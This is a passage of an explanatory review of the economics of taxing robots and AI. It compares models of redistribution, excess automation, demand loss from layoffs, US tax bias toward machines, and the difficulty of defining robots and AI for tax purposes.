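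While the government is redistributing from cognitive to manual workers, AI helps by narrowing the pay gap between them, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital. But if AI improves enough to push cognitive pay below manual pay, the government will want to redistribute the other way. It then has to stop manual workers from cutting their hours to qualify for support meant for cognitive workers, and more AI makes this harder by widening the gap. The best policy is then to tax AI and subsidise both traditional capital and manual work. A basic income would not change either result.

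Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and think it could come soon. But in their model, each person is permanently either a cognitive or a manual worker. If many cognitive workers did switch, they would lower manual pay and narrow the pay gap, which would weaken the case for the tax. The paper doesn't calculate a tax rate or a welfare gain.

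The model also doesn't give a date when the tax should end. Its workers live forever, so no generation retires, and AI doesn't get cheaper on its own. Guerreiro and colleagues criticise the 2014 model that this one builds on for leaving out technical progress. They argue that if the technology keeps improving, the workers whose pay is falling eventually stop working, and a tax meant to raise their pay is no longer useful. By the same reasoning, an AI tax would fade once AI did nearly all cognitive work.

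| Model | Main assumption | Best rate | Duration | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Routine workers lose and cannot change occupation | 5.1%, 2.2%, then 0.6% | Three decades, then zero | 0.21% of consumption |
| Costinot and Werning | Industrial robots affect wages as they did in 1990–2007 | 3.8% to 6.4% | No end date, but may fall as robots spread | Tiny compared with income tax reform |
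| Thuemmel | The government also reforms the income tax | A subsidy, then a tax | The tax starts once robots are cheap | Close to zero |
| Growiec and colleagues | AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay | A subsidy, then a tax; no figures | The tax starts once support goes to cognitive workers | No estimate |

### Known losers, slow retraining and an end date

To act on these models, a government would have to know which workers are losing. The evidence is reasonably good for industrial robots, but a tax on AI could increase inequality, for example by raising accountants' pay relative to cleaners' pay. A general automation tax on both factory robots and office software could have opposing effects on the pay gap. Costinot and Werning's formula would show whether to tax or subsidize AI if somebody had measured AI's effect on pay, but such measurements come late, and even their own 2022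 estimate relies on wage data that end in 2007.

The assumption that workers can't retrain is easier to defend, at least for older people. Guerreiro and colleagues cite research by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, who found that older generations hardly change occupation when relative pay changes, while new generations respond strongly. But Guerreiro and colleagues' model assumes that nobody already working can retrain, including people thirty years from retirement. Some of them probably could, and the model leaves out the fact that a tax that raises pay for routine work gives them less reason to.

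The case for a temporary tax also assumes that young people can enter better occupations. In this scenario, non-routine pay keeps rising, so anyone who can bear the training is safe. If AI also lowers pay in the occupations young people train for, some people in each new generation will lose out through no fault of their own, and there will no longer be a clear reason to end the tax when today's workers retire. Guerreiro and colleagues examine a version in which the numbers of routine and non-routine workers follow a fixed path whatever the government does. The best robot tax is then higher than in their main scenario and declines gradually, with no date at which it reaches zero.

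Even in the main scenario, a government would be tempted to break its promise to end the tax. Young people choose non-routine work partly because the government has said it will do little for future routine workers. Once they have chosen, supporting those who took routine jobs no longer affects anyone's choice, so the government would do better to tax robots again. Guerreiro and colleagues' calculations illustrate this. A plan drawn up in 1988 would have set the tax at 9.1 percent, then 2.9 and 0.7, and ended it in 2018, whereas a plan drawn up in 2018 starts at 5.1 percent. The two plans start with different workforces, which explains part of the difference. If young people expect the tax and the support to return, more of them will choose routine work.

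A timetable creates another problem, which a model with ten-year periods can't show. If firms know that the robot tax will fall from 5.1 to 2.2 percent on a certain date, some will wait until then to buy robots. That would delay displacement, but purchases would then surge while many of the older routine workers are still in their jobs. A gradual reduction would avoid most of this.

The small welfare gains may understate what a tax could do for displaced workers, because Guerreiro and colleagues' model has no unemployment. When a robot becomes cheaper, the operator's wage falls until the firm is willing to keep a person in the job. Costinot and Werning also assume competitive labour markets, and their formula uses changes in wages. But according to Dizikes, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent and the share of people with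 a job by about 0.2 percent. Someone who loses a job usually loses far more than 0.4 percent of their pay. They may also be unable to borrow until they find another, and will spend less in the meantime.

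## The case that firms automate too fast

In the redistribution models of the previous section, a robot tax makes the economy slightly poorer, and a government accepts this to help the people who lose from automation. Some economists make the stronger claim that firms left to themselves automate more than is best for the economy as a whole, so a tax could raise total welfare even if nobody cared about inequality.

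Firms automate too fast only if they adopt machines that are profitable for them but leave society worse off. Job losses alone don't show this, because in a textbook market a displaced worker soon finds other work worth about as much, and the firm's saving roughly equals society's gain. The saving can exceed society's gain if displaced workers can't borrow, if their old jobs paid more than they could earn elsewhere, or if they stop buying what other firms sell.

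### Workers who can't borrow while they retrain

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts with displaced workers, whose income typically drops and then partly recovers as they move to other occupations. These workers would like to borrow against their future pay, but lenders seldom let them, so they cut their spending instead.

The costs of automation also arrive before much of the benefit, which comes once displaced workers have moved into occupations that machines have made more productive. A firm compares money now with money later using the market interest rate. At 2 percent, $100 today is worth about $110 in five years, which is a reasonable exchange for the firm's owners and for workers in safe jobs. But a displaced worker might be unable to borrow and be able to spend 25 percent more in five years than now. If a 1 percent change in spending matters equally to people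 at every income, as the paper assumes, this worker would need at least $125 in five years to make up for losing $100 today. Displaced workers would gladly accept slower automation, which would raise their income in the early years but reduce output somewhat later, but firms have no reason to offer them that trade.

Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government can use this difference to make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. It has to combine a tax on automation with a policy that limits how many displaced workers move into the safe occupations, which keeps up wages there. Some people lose under the tax alone, but the second policy would be hard to run, and Beraja and Zorzi leave it out of their main calculations.

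Those calculations describe the US economy from 1980, when routine occupations employed 56 percent of workers. As machines get cheaper, the pay gap widens until non-routine jobs pay 57 percent more than routine ones. Workers who change occupation are out of work for almost four months on average, and their productivity permanently falls by 18 percent. Workers can save and claim unemployment benefits, but they can't borrow. About a third start with almost no savings, in line with US estimates.

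Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 years under the best policy. That policy taxes purchases of new machines at about 5 percent at first, raises the rate to 6.5 or 7 percent over a decade (the article gives both figures), and lowers it to roughly zero by year 25.

The tax is worth 0.80 percent of consumption to workers who start in routine jobs. Other workers lose 0.19 percent, and people who enter the workforce later lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent, almost the same as the 0.21 percent in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, but it has a different source. Beraja and Zorzi weight people's gains so that moving money from rich to poor doesn't count as a benefit in itself, which leaves only the benefit of giving people income when they most need it.

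It is hard to know how much weight to put on the 0.20 percent figure, though the direction of the result seems much more secure. When Beraja and Zorzi change one assumption at a time, the gains they report range from 0.19 to 0.29 percent. But the abstract of their 2022 working paper put the gain at 4 percent, twenty times as much.

The argument also assumes that the government can't give displaced workers enough money to live on while they retrain. If it could, nobody would need to borrow and there would be no reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to total about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion overall, to benefit routine workers as much as the tax would. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, had a budget of $551 million in 2022. Existing programmes provide very little by comparison, but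 that doesn't prove a government couldn't provide more.

The paper's evidence on AI is mixed. The gain from a tax is larger when the pay gap opens faster than it did in the US data, and AI may well be faster than earlier automation. But Beraja and Zorzi note that AI that works with language tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than machine operators or cashiers. A translator with savings and a good credit record doesn't have the difficulty borrowing that justifies the tax. Beraja and Zorzi also don't conclude that machines should bear a net tax. If a country already subsidises investment for other reasons, their result supports a temporary cut in the subsidy, as in South Korea.

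### Jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere

Replacing the warehouse's packer can make the economy poorer if the job pays more than the packer could earn elsewhere. Suppose it pays 35 percent more. The packer costs the warehouse $23,000 a year but could produce only about $17,000 worth of work in another job. A robot costs $22,000 a year. The warehouse saves $1,000 a year by switching to the robot, but the packer loses $6,000. The economy is $5,000 a year poorer, because it spends $22,000 on a robot to free up $17,000 worth of work.

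Economists call the extra pay a rent. It doesn't include higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) lists several sources of rents: extra pay to motivate staff, union bargaining, licensing rules and social norms. A firm counts the rent as a cost of employing someone because it is part of the wage. For society, the rent is a transfer from the firm to the worker, so avoiding it saves nothing.

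A machine is therefore profitable yet wasteful when it costs less than the worker's wage but more than what the worker could produce elsewhere. If the wage is 35 percent above that amount, a robot has to save the firm more than 26 percent of the wage for society to gain. The robot that moves pallets saves the warehouse only 20 percent, or $5,500 on a $27,500 wage, so it leaves the economy about $1,600 a year poorer.

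If a machine could do either of two jobs equally well, a firm saves more by replacing the better-paid worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation will therefore be concentrated in jobs with high rents, even if inventors are just as likely to find ways to automate other jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used US data from 1980 to 2016 to test whether automation removes the best-paid jobs open to a group, such as men of a certain age and education. If it does, its effect on pay should be greatest fairly high up within that group. They found the largest effects between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They also measured rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, more directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations, the pay people lose after a layoff, and how rarely people quit. Groups more exposed to automation moved further out of high-rent jobs. On average,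 the automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives.

By their estimate, automation cut costs enough to raise US productivity by 3 percent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of this. Productivity rose by only 0.3 to 1.3 percent on balance. (Restrepo has been a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council since May 2025.)

Since the net effect was still positive, these estimates don't suggest that the US would have been better off without automation. The waste comes from machines that save firms little beyond the rent, and a tax would ideally stop only those. For the packer's job, the right tax is 35 percent of the robot's cost, equal to the rent. But rents vary from job to job, and in a job that pays none, a uniform tax at that rate would block worthwhile robots that save up to 26 percent of the wage. It would also raise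 the cost of machines in tasks that people stopped doing long ago, where no rent is left to protect.

Governments may have better remedies than a tax on automation. Rents also lead firms to hire too few people in well-paid jobs, and the tax only partly corrects this. Subsidizing employment in those jobs would correct both the low hiring and the excess automation, although taxpayers may not want to support relatively good jobs. If a rent comes from an unnecessary licensing rule, the government could change the rule.

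The main theoretical objection is that workers and firms could prevent wasteful automation by agreeing to lower pay. The packer would rather take a pay cut to $21,900 than lose $6,000, and at that wage the warehouse would rather keep the packer than buy the robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the inefficiency disappears if the two sides bargain over jobs as well as pay. Their model holds each job's rent fixed, although their argument requires only that rents don't adjust fully. Workers did move out of high-rent jobs, which supports this assumption because it suggests that pay cuts did not save those jobs. But some of the pay differences they treat as rents may reflect skills that the data don't record, in which case the waste is smaller.

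The data cover machines that took over work such as welding, painting and filing, so they don't show how large the rents are in the jobs AI is taking over. Those rents could be high in licensed professions and low in occupations where freelancers already compete on price.

### Laid-off workers as other firms' customers

The third argument is that laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to firms other than the one that laid them off. Falk and Tsoukalas base *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026) on this observation.

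Take an industry with *N* identical firms. Having a person do a task costs *w*, having AI do it costs *c*, and the firm saves *s* = *w* − *c* by switching. The laid-off worker recovers a share *η* of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

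The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only *ℓ*/*N*. Its rivals lose the rest. Once the firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs *kα*, and the firm stops when this uses up its remaining gain:

*α* (each firm alone) = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of the lost sales:

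*α* (all firms together) = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

The difference between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. It is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors.

Suppose there are ten firms with 100 tasks each. A worker costs $50,000 a year per task and AI costs $20,000, so automating a task saves $30,000. Laid-off workers recover half their pay, and workers spend 60 percent of their income in the industry, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $15,000. The firm that automates loses only $1,500 of this. If *k* is $60,000, each firm automates 47.5 percent of its tasks, although 25 percent would be best for the ten firms together.

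At 47.5 percent automation, each firm earns about $36,000 a year more than if nobody had automated. If they all cut back to 25 percent, each would earn $187,500 more than with no automation, and workers would lose less. But a single firm that cut back to 25 percent while the others did not would lose about $152,000 a year, so none does. A voluntary agreement would not last, because every firm would gain by breaking it.

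A Pigouvian tax removes the temptation by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose:

tax per automated task = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

In the example, the tax is $13,500. It cuts the firm's gain from automating the first task from $28,500 to $15,000, and the firm stops automating at 25 percent. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, they earn the full $187,500. It could also spend the money on retraining, which would raise *η* and allow a lower tax.

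The tax in the example is 68 percent of the AI's cost, more than ten times the rates in the redistribution models. This figure depends on the values chosen for *λ* and *η*. But the formula gives a high tax whenever workers spend much of their pay in the industry and recover little of it after a layoff, because the tax then approaches the spending lost with each wage.

### Why a profit tax or basic income changes nothing in the model

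Falk and Tsoukalas argue that two popular alternatives would leave firms automating just as much. The first is a proportional tax on profits. If the rate is 30 percent, a task that would have added $100 to profit adds $70, and one that would have lost $100 loses $70, so the firm still automates the same tasks. The corporate tax dropped out of the user cost under expensing for the same reason. The result should hold well for AI services bought by subscription, since a firm can usually deduct the fee in the year it pays. A profit tax would affect investment in hardware if the firm had to spread the deduction over several years.

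The second is a basic income that everyone receives whether or not they have a job. It adds a fixed amount to the industry's sales, and each firm gets an equal share of that amount however much it automates. Firms are richer and workers have more to live on, but a firm still saves as much from its next layoff as before and loses as much in sales, so the share of tasks done by AI stays at 47.5 percent. If the extra sales attract new firms into the industry, *N* rises and the gap widens slightly.

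The result assumes that the size of the basic income is fixed. If the government raised it as layoffs spread, each layoff would reduce the industry's sales by less, and the gap would narrow. Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs, such as wage insurance, also narrow the gap, because they raise *η*. Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result doesn't cover every form of basic income. It also concerns only whether the payment slows automation, and most supporters of a basic income want it for other reasons.

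### Whether anything replaces the lost spending

The wages that firms stop paying go partly to profit and partly to the companies that supply the AI. If those who receive the money spend it, the industry's loss of customers may be temporary or may never occur.

Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners reduces automation only slightly. In the example, if owners spend half their profits in the industry, each firm automates 45.5 percent of its tasks instead of 47.5. Firms still automate until the last task adds almost nothing to profit, so automating that task gives owners little extra to spend.

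Owners may spend much less than half. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates that each extra dollar that AI adds to share values raises consumption by about 1.6 cents, because most shares belong to people who spend little of any increase in their wealth. A dollar of share value might represent only five cents of profit a year, so 1.6 cents would be about a third of the annual profit. That is still a far smaller fraction than a typical worker spends out of a wage.

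The model also leaves out the benefit of lower prices, because Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in dollars. In the basic version, AI does each task exactly as well as a person, so the industry produces as much as before. When spending falls by 5 percent, the price falls by 5 percent, and people who still have their income can buy more with it. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge the omission when they consider AI that produces more per task than a person does. In that case the gap widens, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but consumers gain more too. Lower prices make it less certain that society as a whole loses, but they don't get the firms out of their trap, since each firm's sales in dollars still fall.

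Investment could make up for lost consumer spending if owners' savings paid for new machines and buildings, but that depends heavily on interest rates. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and capitalists save much of their income. Automation shifts income from workers to capitalists, so consumption falls. If the central bank does nothing, firms expect weak sales and invest less, causing a slump with high unemployment. As in *The AI Layoff Trap*, individual firms' cost-cutting reduces their combined sales.

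But if the central bank sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom. Investment rises first, as firms build the machines needed to use the new technology. Workers' consumption rises later, because the economy grows enough to more than offset their smaller share of it. Fornaro and Wolf argue that policy may determine which outcome occurs, but they don't predict either one.

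*The AI Layoff Trap* does not include a central bank. If the example had one that restored a fixed share of any spending that layoffs remove, *ℓ* would shrink by that share.

| What replaces the lost spending | Tasks each firm automates | Best share for all firms together | Tax per task that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% | 25% | $13,500 |
| Owners spend half their profits in the industry | 45.5% | 25% | $13,500 |
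| Central bank restores 80% | 49.5% | 45% | $2,700 |
| Central bank restores 100% | 50% | 50% | $0 |

(The tax in the second row assumes that the government returns the revenue to the owners.)

If the central bank fully succeeds, firms automate slightly more than before, but this is no longer too much. The result in *The AI Layoff Trap* therefore still holds with owners' spending included, but not if a central bank keeps total spending on track. Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that only an automation tax can fix the problem holds among the policies they compare, which don't include monetary policy.

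Central banks face limits, though. Fornaro and Wolf find that keeping everyone employed during the early stages of automation raises inflation. Firms need fewer workers at the going wage, so real wages have to fall. Since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead. Later on, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero, which a central bank can't easily deliver. Some of the lost spending is then not recovered, which again gives a reason to tax automation. But Fornaro and Wolf recommend supporting monetary policy with employment subsidies or lower labour taxes, because these reduce firms' costs, while a tax on machines would raise them.

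Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, give an idea of how large the interest rate cuts might be. Their model, built at the Bank of Canada, has one sector that adopts AI and one that doesn't, and wages that can't fall at first. When AI replaces workers, the central bank has to cut its rate by 3.34 percentage points to restore full employment. When AI makes workers more productive and raises output by the same amount, a cut of 1.48 points is enough. A central bank with a 3 percent rate couldn't make the larger cut without going below zero. Lower rates also increase spending in the sector without AI, which has no unemployed workers to hire, so prices there go up. Brault and colleagues add that supporting jobs at existing wages may delay workers' move to the other work that AI eventually requires. An automation tax could cause the same delay.

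The lost-demand argument is therefore strongest when layoffs are rapid, interest rates are already low and displaced workers receive little support. It would reverse if AI led displaced workers to better-paid jobs. Their spending would then rise, each firm would capture only part of the benefit, and the formula would produce a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers laid off in earlier waves suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. They suggest looking for industries with many competing firms in which profits fall as layoffs spread, a pattern that ordinary models of cost-cutting technology would not easily explain. In March 2026 they thought displacement was still too limited for this pattern to appear.

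## The case that tax law already favours machines over workers

Even if markets worked perfectly, existing taxes could lead firms to automate too much. In his August 2026 essay, Bill Gates complained that a US employer owes payroll tax on a new hire but can usually deduct the price of a robot at once. Pringle quotes his conclusion: "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

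His example is only half right. Firms also deduct wages in the year they pay them, so expensing a robot just gives its cost the same corporate tax treatment as wages. Any tax advantage for robots has to come from other taxes, such as those on pay, which don't apply to robots.

### Effective tax rates since 2000

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, added up the US taxes on workers and on machines. For labour, they calculated how much of a firm's total spending on an employee benefits the employee. Payroll tax takes 15.3 percent of salaries, and income tax takes about 10 percent. Health insurance and pension contributions are tax-free, but workers seem to value a dollar of them at about 65 cents, so Acemoglu and colleagues counted the other 35 cents as a tax. This gives an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5 percent.

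For machines, they compared what a machine earns after wear with what investors keep:

effective tax rate = 1 − (return investors keep / return the machine earns after wear)

The effective tax rate on a machine depends on who buys it and how they pay for it. When a corporation can expense its software and buys it with shareholders' money, the corporate tax drops out and only the shareholders' own taxes remain. These average 12 to 15 percent, partly because tax-exempt funds and accounts hold much of the stock. The warehouse table showed a zero rate because it left these taxes out. If the corporation borrows instead, it also deducts the interest. It saves 21 cents of tax on each dollar of interest, while lenders pay an average of about 17 cents of tax on that dollar, so the effective rate is about minus 5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues averaged over such cases.

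| | 2000 | 2010s | After the 2017 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate on labour | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Effective tax rate on equipment and software | 20% | 10% | 5% |

More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall from 20 to 10 percent. The average tax rate on corporate profits also fell, from 35 percent in 2000 to 17.5 percent in 2018.

The 5 percent estimate assumes full expensing, which the 2017 reform began to phase out after 2022. A July 2025 law made full expensing permanent for eligible property that firms acquire after 19 January 2025, according to the IRS (2026), the US tax agency. The estimate is still a reasonable guide, though it may be slightly high, since the same law relaxed the limits on deducting interest, as Leddy reports. Manufacturers can also write off new factory buildings that they start using before 2031, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS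 Publishes Notice Providing Interim Guidance on Special Depreciation Allowance* (2026).

The 2025 law also lets firms deduct domestic research spending immediately. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over several years, as Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains. The change favours some workers as well as machines, because much research spending is researchers' pay, which the old rule taxed more heavily than equipment.

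### A dollar on a worker and a dollar on software

The two effective rates are not directly comparable, because the labour rate applies to the whole cost of a worker, while the capital rate applies only to the return on an investment after depreciation. When a firm spends a dollar on an employee, taxes and undervalued benefits take 25.5 cents.

Now suppose that owning software costs the firm a dollar a year. In the data that Acemoglu and colleagues use, software loses about 25 percent of its value each year and shareholders need a return of about 4.4 percent. So about 85 cents of the dollar covers the lost value, and 15 cents is return. A 5 percent tax on that return is less than one cent.

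The gap is therefore wider than the effective rates suggest. But by the same calculation, tax cuts for capital have done little to make software cheaper. In 2000, when the rate was 20 percent, the tax was about 3 cents per dollar. All the cuts since then have lowered the yearly cost of software by 2 or 3 percent, which matters only for tasks where a worker and a machine cost nearly the same. Most of the difference in tax comes from the 25.5 cents on the worker.

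### Why this could justify an automation tax

The warehouse's packer costs $23,000 a year and keeps about $17,100 of it after tax. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that workers would accept as little as 15 percent below the going wage, because people who lose a job typically earn 5 to 25 percent less in the long run. On that assumption, the packer would do the work for about $14,600. The robot costs $22,000. If buying it leaves one fewer person employed, society replaces $14,600 worth of someone's time with a $22,000 machine and loses $7,400. Even without the 15 percent gap, the loss would be about $4,900. As before, there is no loss if the packer finds equally productive work elsewhere.

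The best remedy in this model is to correct the taxes on labour and capital. A government should tax more lightly whatever people would supply much less of if it were taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues use nearly equal supply elasticities for labour (0.7) and capital (0.65), so the best tax rates would be similar if labour markets worked perfectly. With the 15 percent gap, the best rates are 18.2 percent on labour and 26.7 percent on capital. At those rates, firms automate the right amount and an automation tax has no purpose, in line with Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem.

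The case for an automation tax arises if a government can't make that reform, for instance because it fears that capital would leave the country. The simulations compare several reforms with the tax system of the 2010s:

| Reform | Employment | Output after wear | Welfare, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on labour and capital | +4.02% | +0.44% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax of 10.15% alone | +1.14% | −0.10% | +0.09% |
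| Automation tax of 12.9%, with the capital tax cut to 8.4% | +1.59% | +0.16% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax of 13.1%, with the labour tax cut to 24.9% | +1.96% | +0.20% | +0.18% |

The automation tax reduces output only slightly because the machines it stops firms from adopting would have saved them little money. But the welfare gain is also small, at 0.09 percent, which is worth $45 a year to a household that spends $50,000.

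Unlike a usual robot tax, this automation tax applies only to tasks that people still do almost as cheaply as machines. In the warehouse, it would fall on a packing robot but not on the robot that moves pallets. The government would gain mainly from taxes on the human packer's pay. Acemoglu and colleagues would even cut the tax on machines that are much better than people at a task, because these machines raise output, which increases demand for workers in other tasks.

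The simulations probably exaggerate how much capital taxes affect automation. In them, capital wears out at only 5.5 percent a year, so taxable returns make up more than half of its cost. For software, such returns are about 15 percent of the cost.

### Whether the gap in tax rates is a bias

One objection is that payroll taxes aren't entirely a tax from the worker's point of view. They pay for pensions and for health care in old age, and someone who earns more usually gets a larger pension. If workers valued these benefits at half of what they pay in, the effective rate on labour would be about 19 percent. If they valued them in full, it would be about 12 percent, still more than double the rate on software. On the other hand, people who find work often lose means-tested or unemployment benefits, and counting this loss as a tax would raise the rate on labour to 33.5 percent.

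A more serious objection is that low taxes on investment may be right even if taxes on labour are much higher. The best tax on capital depends on how strongly its supply responds to the after-tax return. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, calls the paper's assumed elasticity of 0.65 "potentially controversial" and points to estimates between 6 and 14. In the published discussion, Robert Hall also found 0.65 extremely low and suggested that if supply is perfectly elastic, the best capital tax is around 10 percent rather than 27 percent. Lawrence Katz added that investors can move their money abroad.

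These disagreements could overturn the result. Under the formulas that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the bias against labour disappears at an elasticity of about 3 if capital is taxed at 10 percent, or about 6 if it is taxed at 5 percent. Acemoglu replied that a single firm may obtain capital very easily, but that the total supply depends on how much households save, where the best estimates are near 0.7. He acknowledged that the evidence is noisy. The estimates of 6 to 14 come from a temporary US write-off, which encouraged firms to bring purchases forward, so they probably overstate the response to a permanent tax. An elasticity of 3 is harder to rule out, particularly for a country that attracts foreign capital.

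There are other reasons to favour investment. Some firms can't borrow enough to buy worthwhile machines, so the economy may have too few machines as well as too few jobs. When Acemoglu and colleagues assume that capital faces the same 15 percent friction as labour, the gains from reform fall by about half. James Poterba, another participant in the discussion, said that new equipment may help technology spread to other firms, and that low taxes on software may make up for the difficulty of patenting it.

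### Taxes that machines generate later

A write-off also looks more generous than it is if one ignores later taxes. Zwick points out that it changes when a firm deducts the price of a machine, not how much it deducts, so lower tax revenue now means higher tax revenue later. Suppose a firm spends $100 on software that brings in $150 a year later and is then worthless. The write-off saves the firm $21 now, but the firm pays $31.50 in tax the following year. The government collects more than it gave up, even with interest. It would only break even if the software earned just enough to be worth buying.

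This weakens the complaint that profitable machines escape tax, but it does not remove the bias that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. That bias concerns machines that barely pay for themselves, because a small change in tax could stop firms from buying them.

The people who make the machines also pay tax. If the 85 cents that replaces worn-out software all went to domestic developers taxed like other workers, the firm's dollar would generate about 22 cents in tax, not much less than the 25.5 cents on an employee. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the money becomes profit or goes abroad. Whether these taxes should count depends on what the developers would otherwise have done. If they would have had other jobs, the government would have collected the tax anyway. The same is true of the packer.

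Automation should not reduce government revenue if later taxes make up for the lost taxes on labour. In the 2024 version of *Automation and Taxation*, Kerstin Hötte, Angelos Theodorakopoulos and Pantelis Koutroumpis tested this in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They compared changes in tax revenue with changes in the number of robots and the amount of information technology per hour worked, and allowed the relationship to differ before and after 2008.

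Before 2008, countries whose robot use grew faster collected less tax. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread in the data) was associated with about 7 percent less total revenue and 11 percent less revenue from capital. (The paper's text gives 0.07 and 0.12 percent, but its estimates are for the logarithm of revenue, so they imply effects about a hundred times as large.) The link disappeared after 2007. Information technology was weakly linked to lower total revenue throughout.

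Labour taxes show no clear decline in either period. The early fall in revenue came mainly from capital taxes, and the link between robots and capital taxes before 2008 is not statistically significant when Germany is excluded. Hötte and colleagues conclude that falling revenue is not a good reason for a robot tax, although they don't claim to have measured cause and effect. Their data end before firms began using AI for much office work. In most of these countries, taxes on labour and capital stayed roughly constant relative to each other, so the growing tax advantage for machines estimated for the US is not a general trend.

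### Ending a tax break, cutting payroll taxes or adding a tax

If the law favours machines, the easiest correction to legislate is to end expensing, which would act as a quasi-robot tax. But this would raise the cost of all equipment, including tools that make workers more productive. In simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, cutting the tax on capital from 20 to 10 percent increased automation but also raised employment by 1 percent. Reversing the cut would therefore reduce employment unless the government used the revenue to help workers.

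Cutting payroll taxes makes workers cheaper in every task without requiring the government to decide which machines count as automation. If the packer's $23,000 includes the employer's half of the payroll tax, cutting that half by two-thirds would make the packer slightly cheaper than the robot, provided the packer's wage didn't rise in response. But the government would also lose revenue on millions of jobs that no machine threatens. Even so, in the simulations, a labour tax cut that gave up as much revenue as the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the 2010s would have raised employment by 3.6 percent. Each additional job would have cost the government about $46,000, compared with $163,000 under the capital tax cuts.

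The revenue from ending tax breaks could pay for lower payroll taxes. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a US budget watchdog, puts the cost of the 2025 law's domestic business provisions at more than $500 billion over ten years. Ending expensing would recover part of that, but mostly in the early years, because firms would still eventually deduct the full price of their equipment.

An automation tax could also help pay for lower labour taxes. Furgasė and Miceikienė modelled this combination with robot taxes of 5, 10 and 20 percent. Employment was lower than with the labour tax cut alone, and the robot tax did not raise enough to pay for the cut. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the robot tax, because a government that only cut labour taxes would still have to make up the lost revenue. But the shortfall is a problem for anyone who hopes to shift the tax burden from workers to robots.

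In the simulations, adding an automation tax is better than doing nothing, but only because the tax applies to the right tasks. Katz doubts that a tax office could identify those tasks, since two programs in the same tax category may have opposite effects on the people who use them. Acemoglu agrees that more thought is needed about whether such a tax is practical. If it isn't, he would reduce the tax advantages of capital and cut payroll taxes instead.

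## What exactly would be taxed

Every tax discussed so far requires a tax office to tell which machines count as automation. For factory robots, it could start from the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled manipulator, used in industrial automation, that users can reprogram for different jobs and that moves along three or more programmable axes. Robot statistics follow this definition, including the counts Acemoglu and Restrepo used to estimate how robots affect pay.

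Each condition excludes some machines that replace people. An arm that packs boxes in the warehouse meets the definition, but a machine built only to fill and seal one size of box doesn't, because it has a single purpose. A driverless cart that carries pallets probably isn't a manipulator, because it has no arm. Self-checkout tills and cash machines also fall outside the definition, as does all software, including chatbots that answer customers' questions, because software has no axes.

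A tax on ISO robots would therefore push firms toward machines the tax doesn't cover. The warehouse could buy a conveyor and a box sealer instead of a robot arm, and the packer would be out of work either way. A fixed charge per robot would also lead to disputes over how to count them, since two arms that share a controller might be one robot or two. Taxing the price avoids that problem, but it gives sellers a reason to charge less for the arm and more for its software and maintenance.

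A broader definition of a robot, such as any machine that does work a person could do, covers too much because it includes tractors, dishwashers and spreadsheets.

### Where AI begins and ends

AI is even harder to define for tax purposes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider a tax on AI developers. A company that trains a large model from scratch is clearly a developer. It is less clear whether a retailer counts as one if it trains someone else's model a little further on its own customer emails, or gets a similar result by writing the model long instructions. The law could set a minimum threshold based on the size of the model, the amount of training data, the computing power used or the firm's revenue, but any threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it and may soon be out of date.

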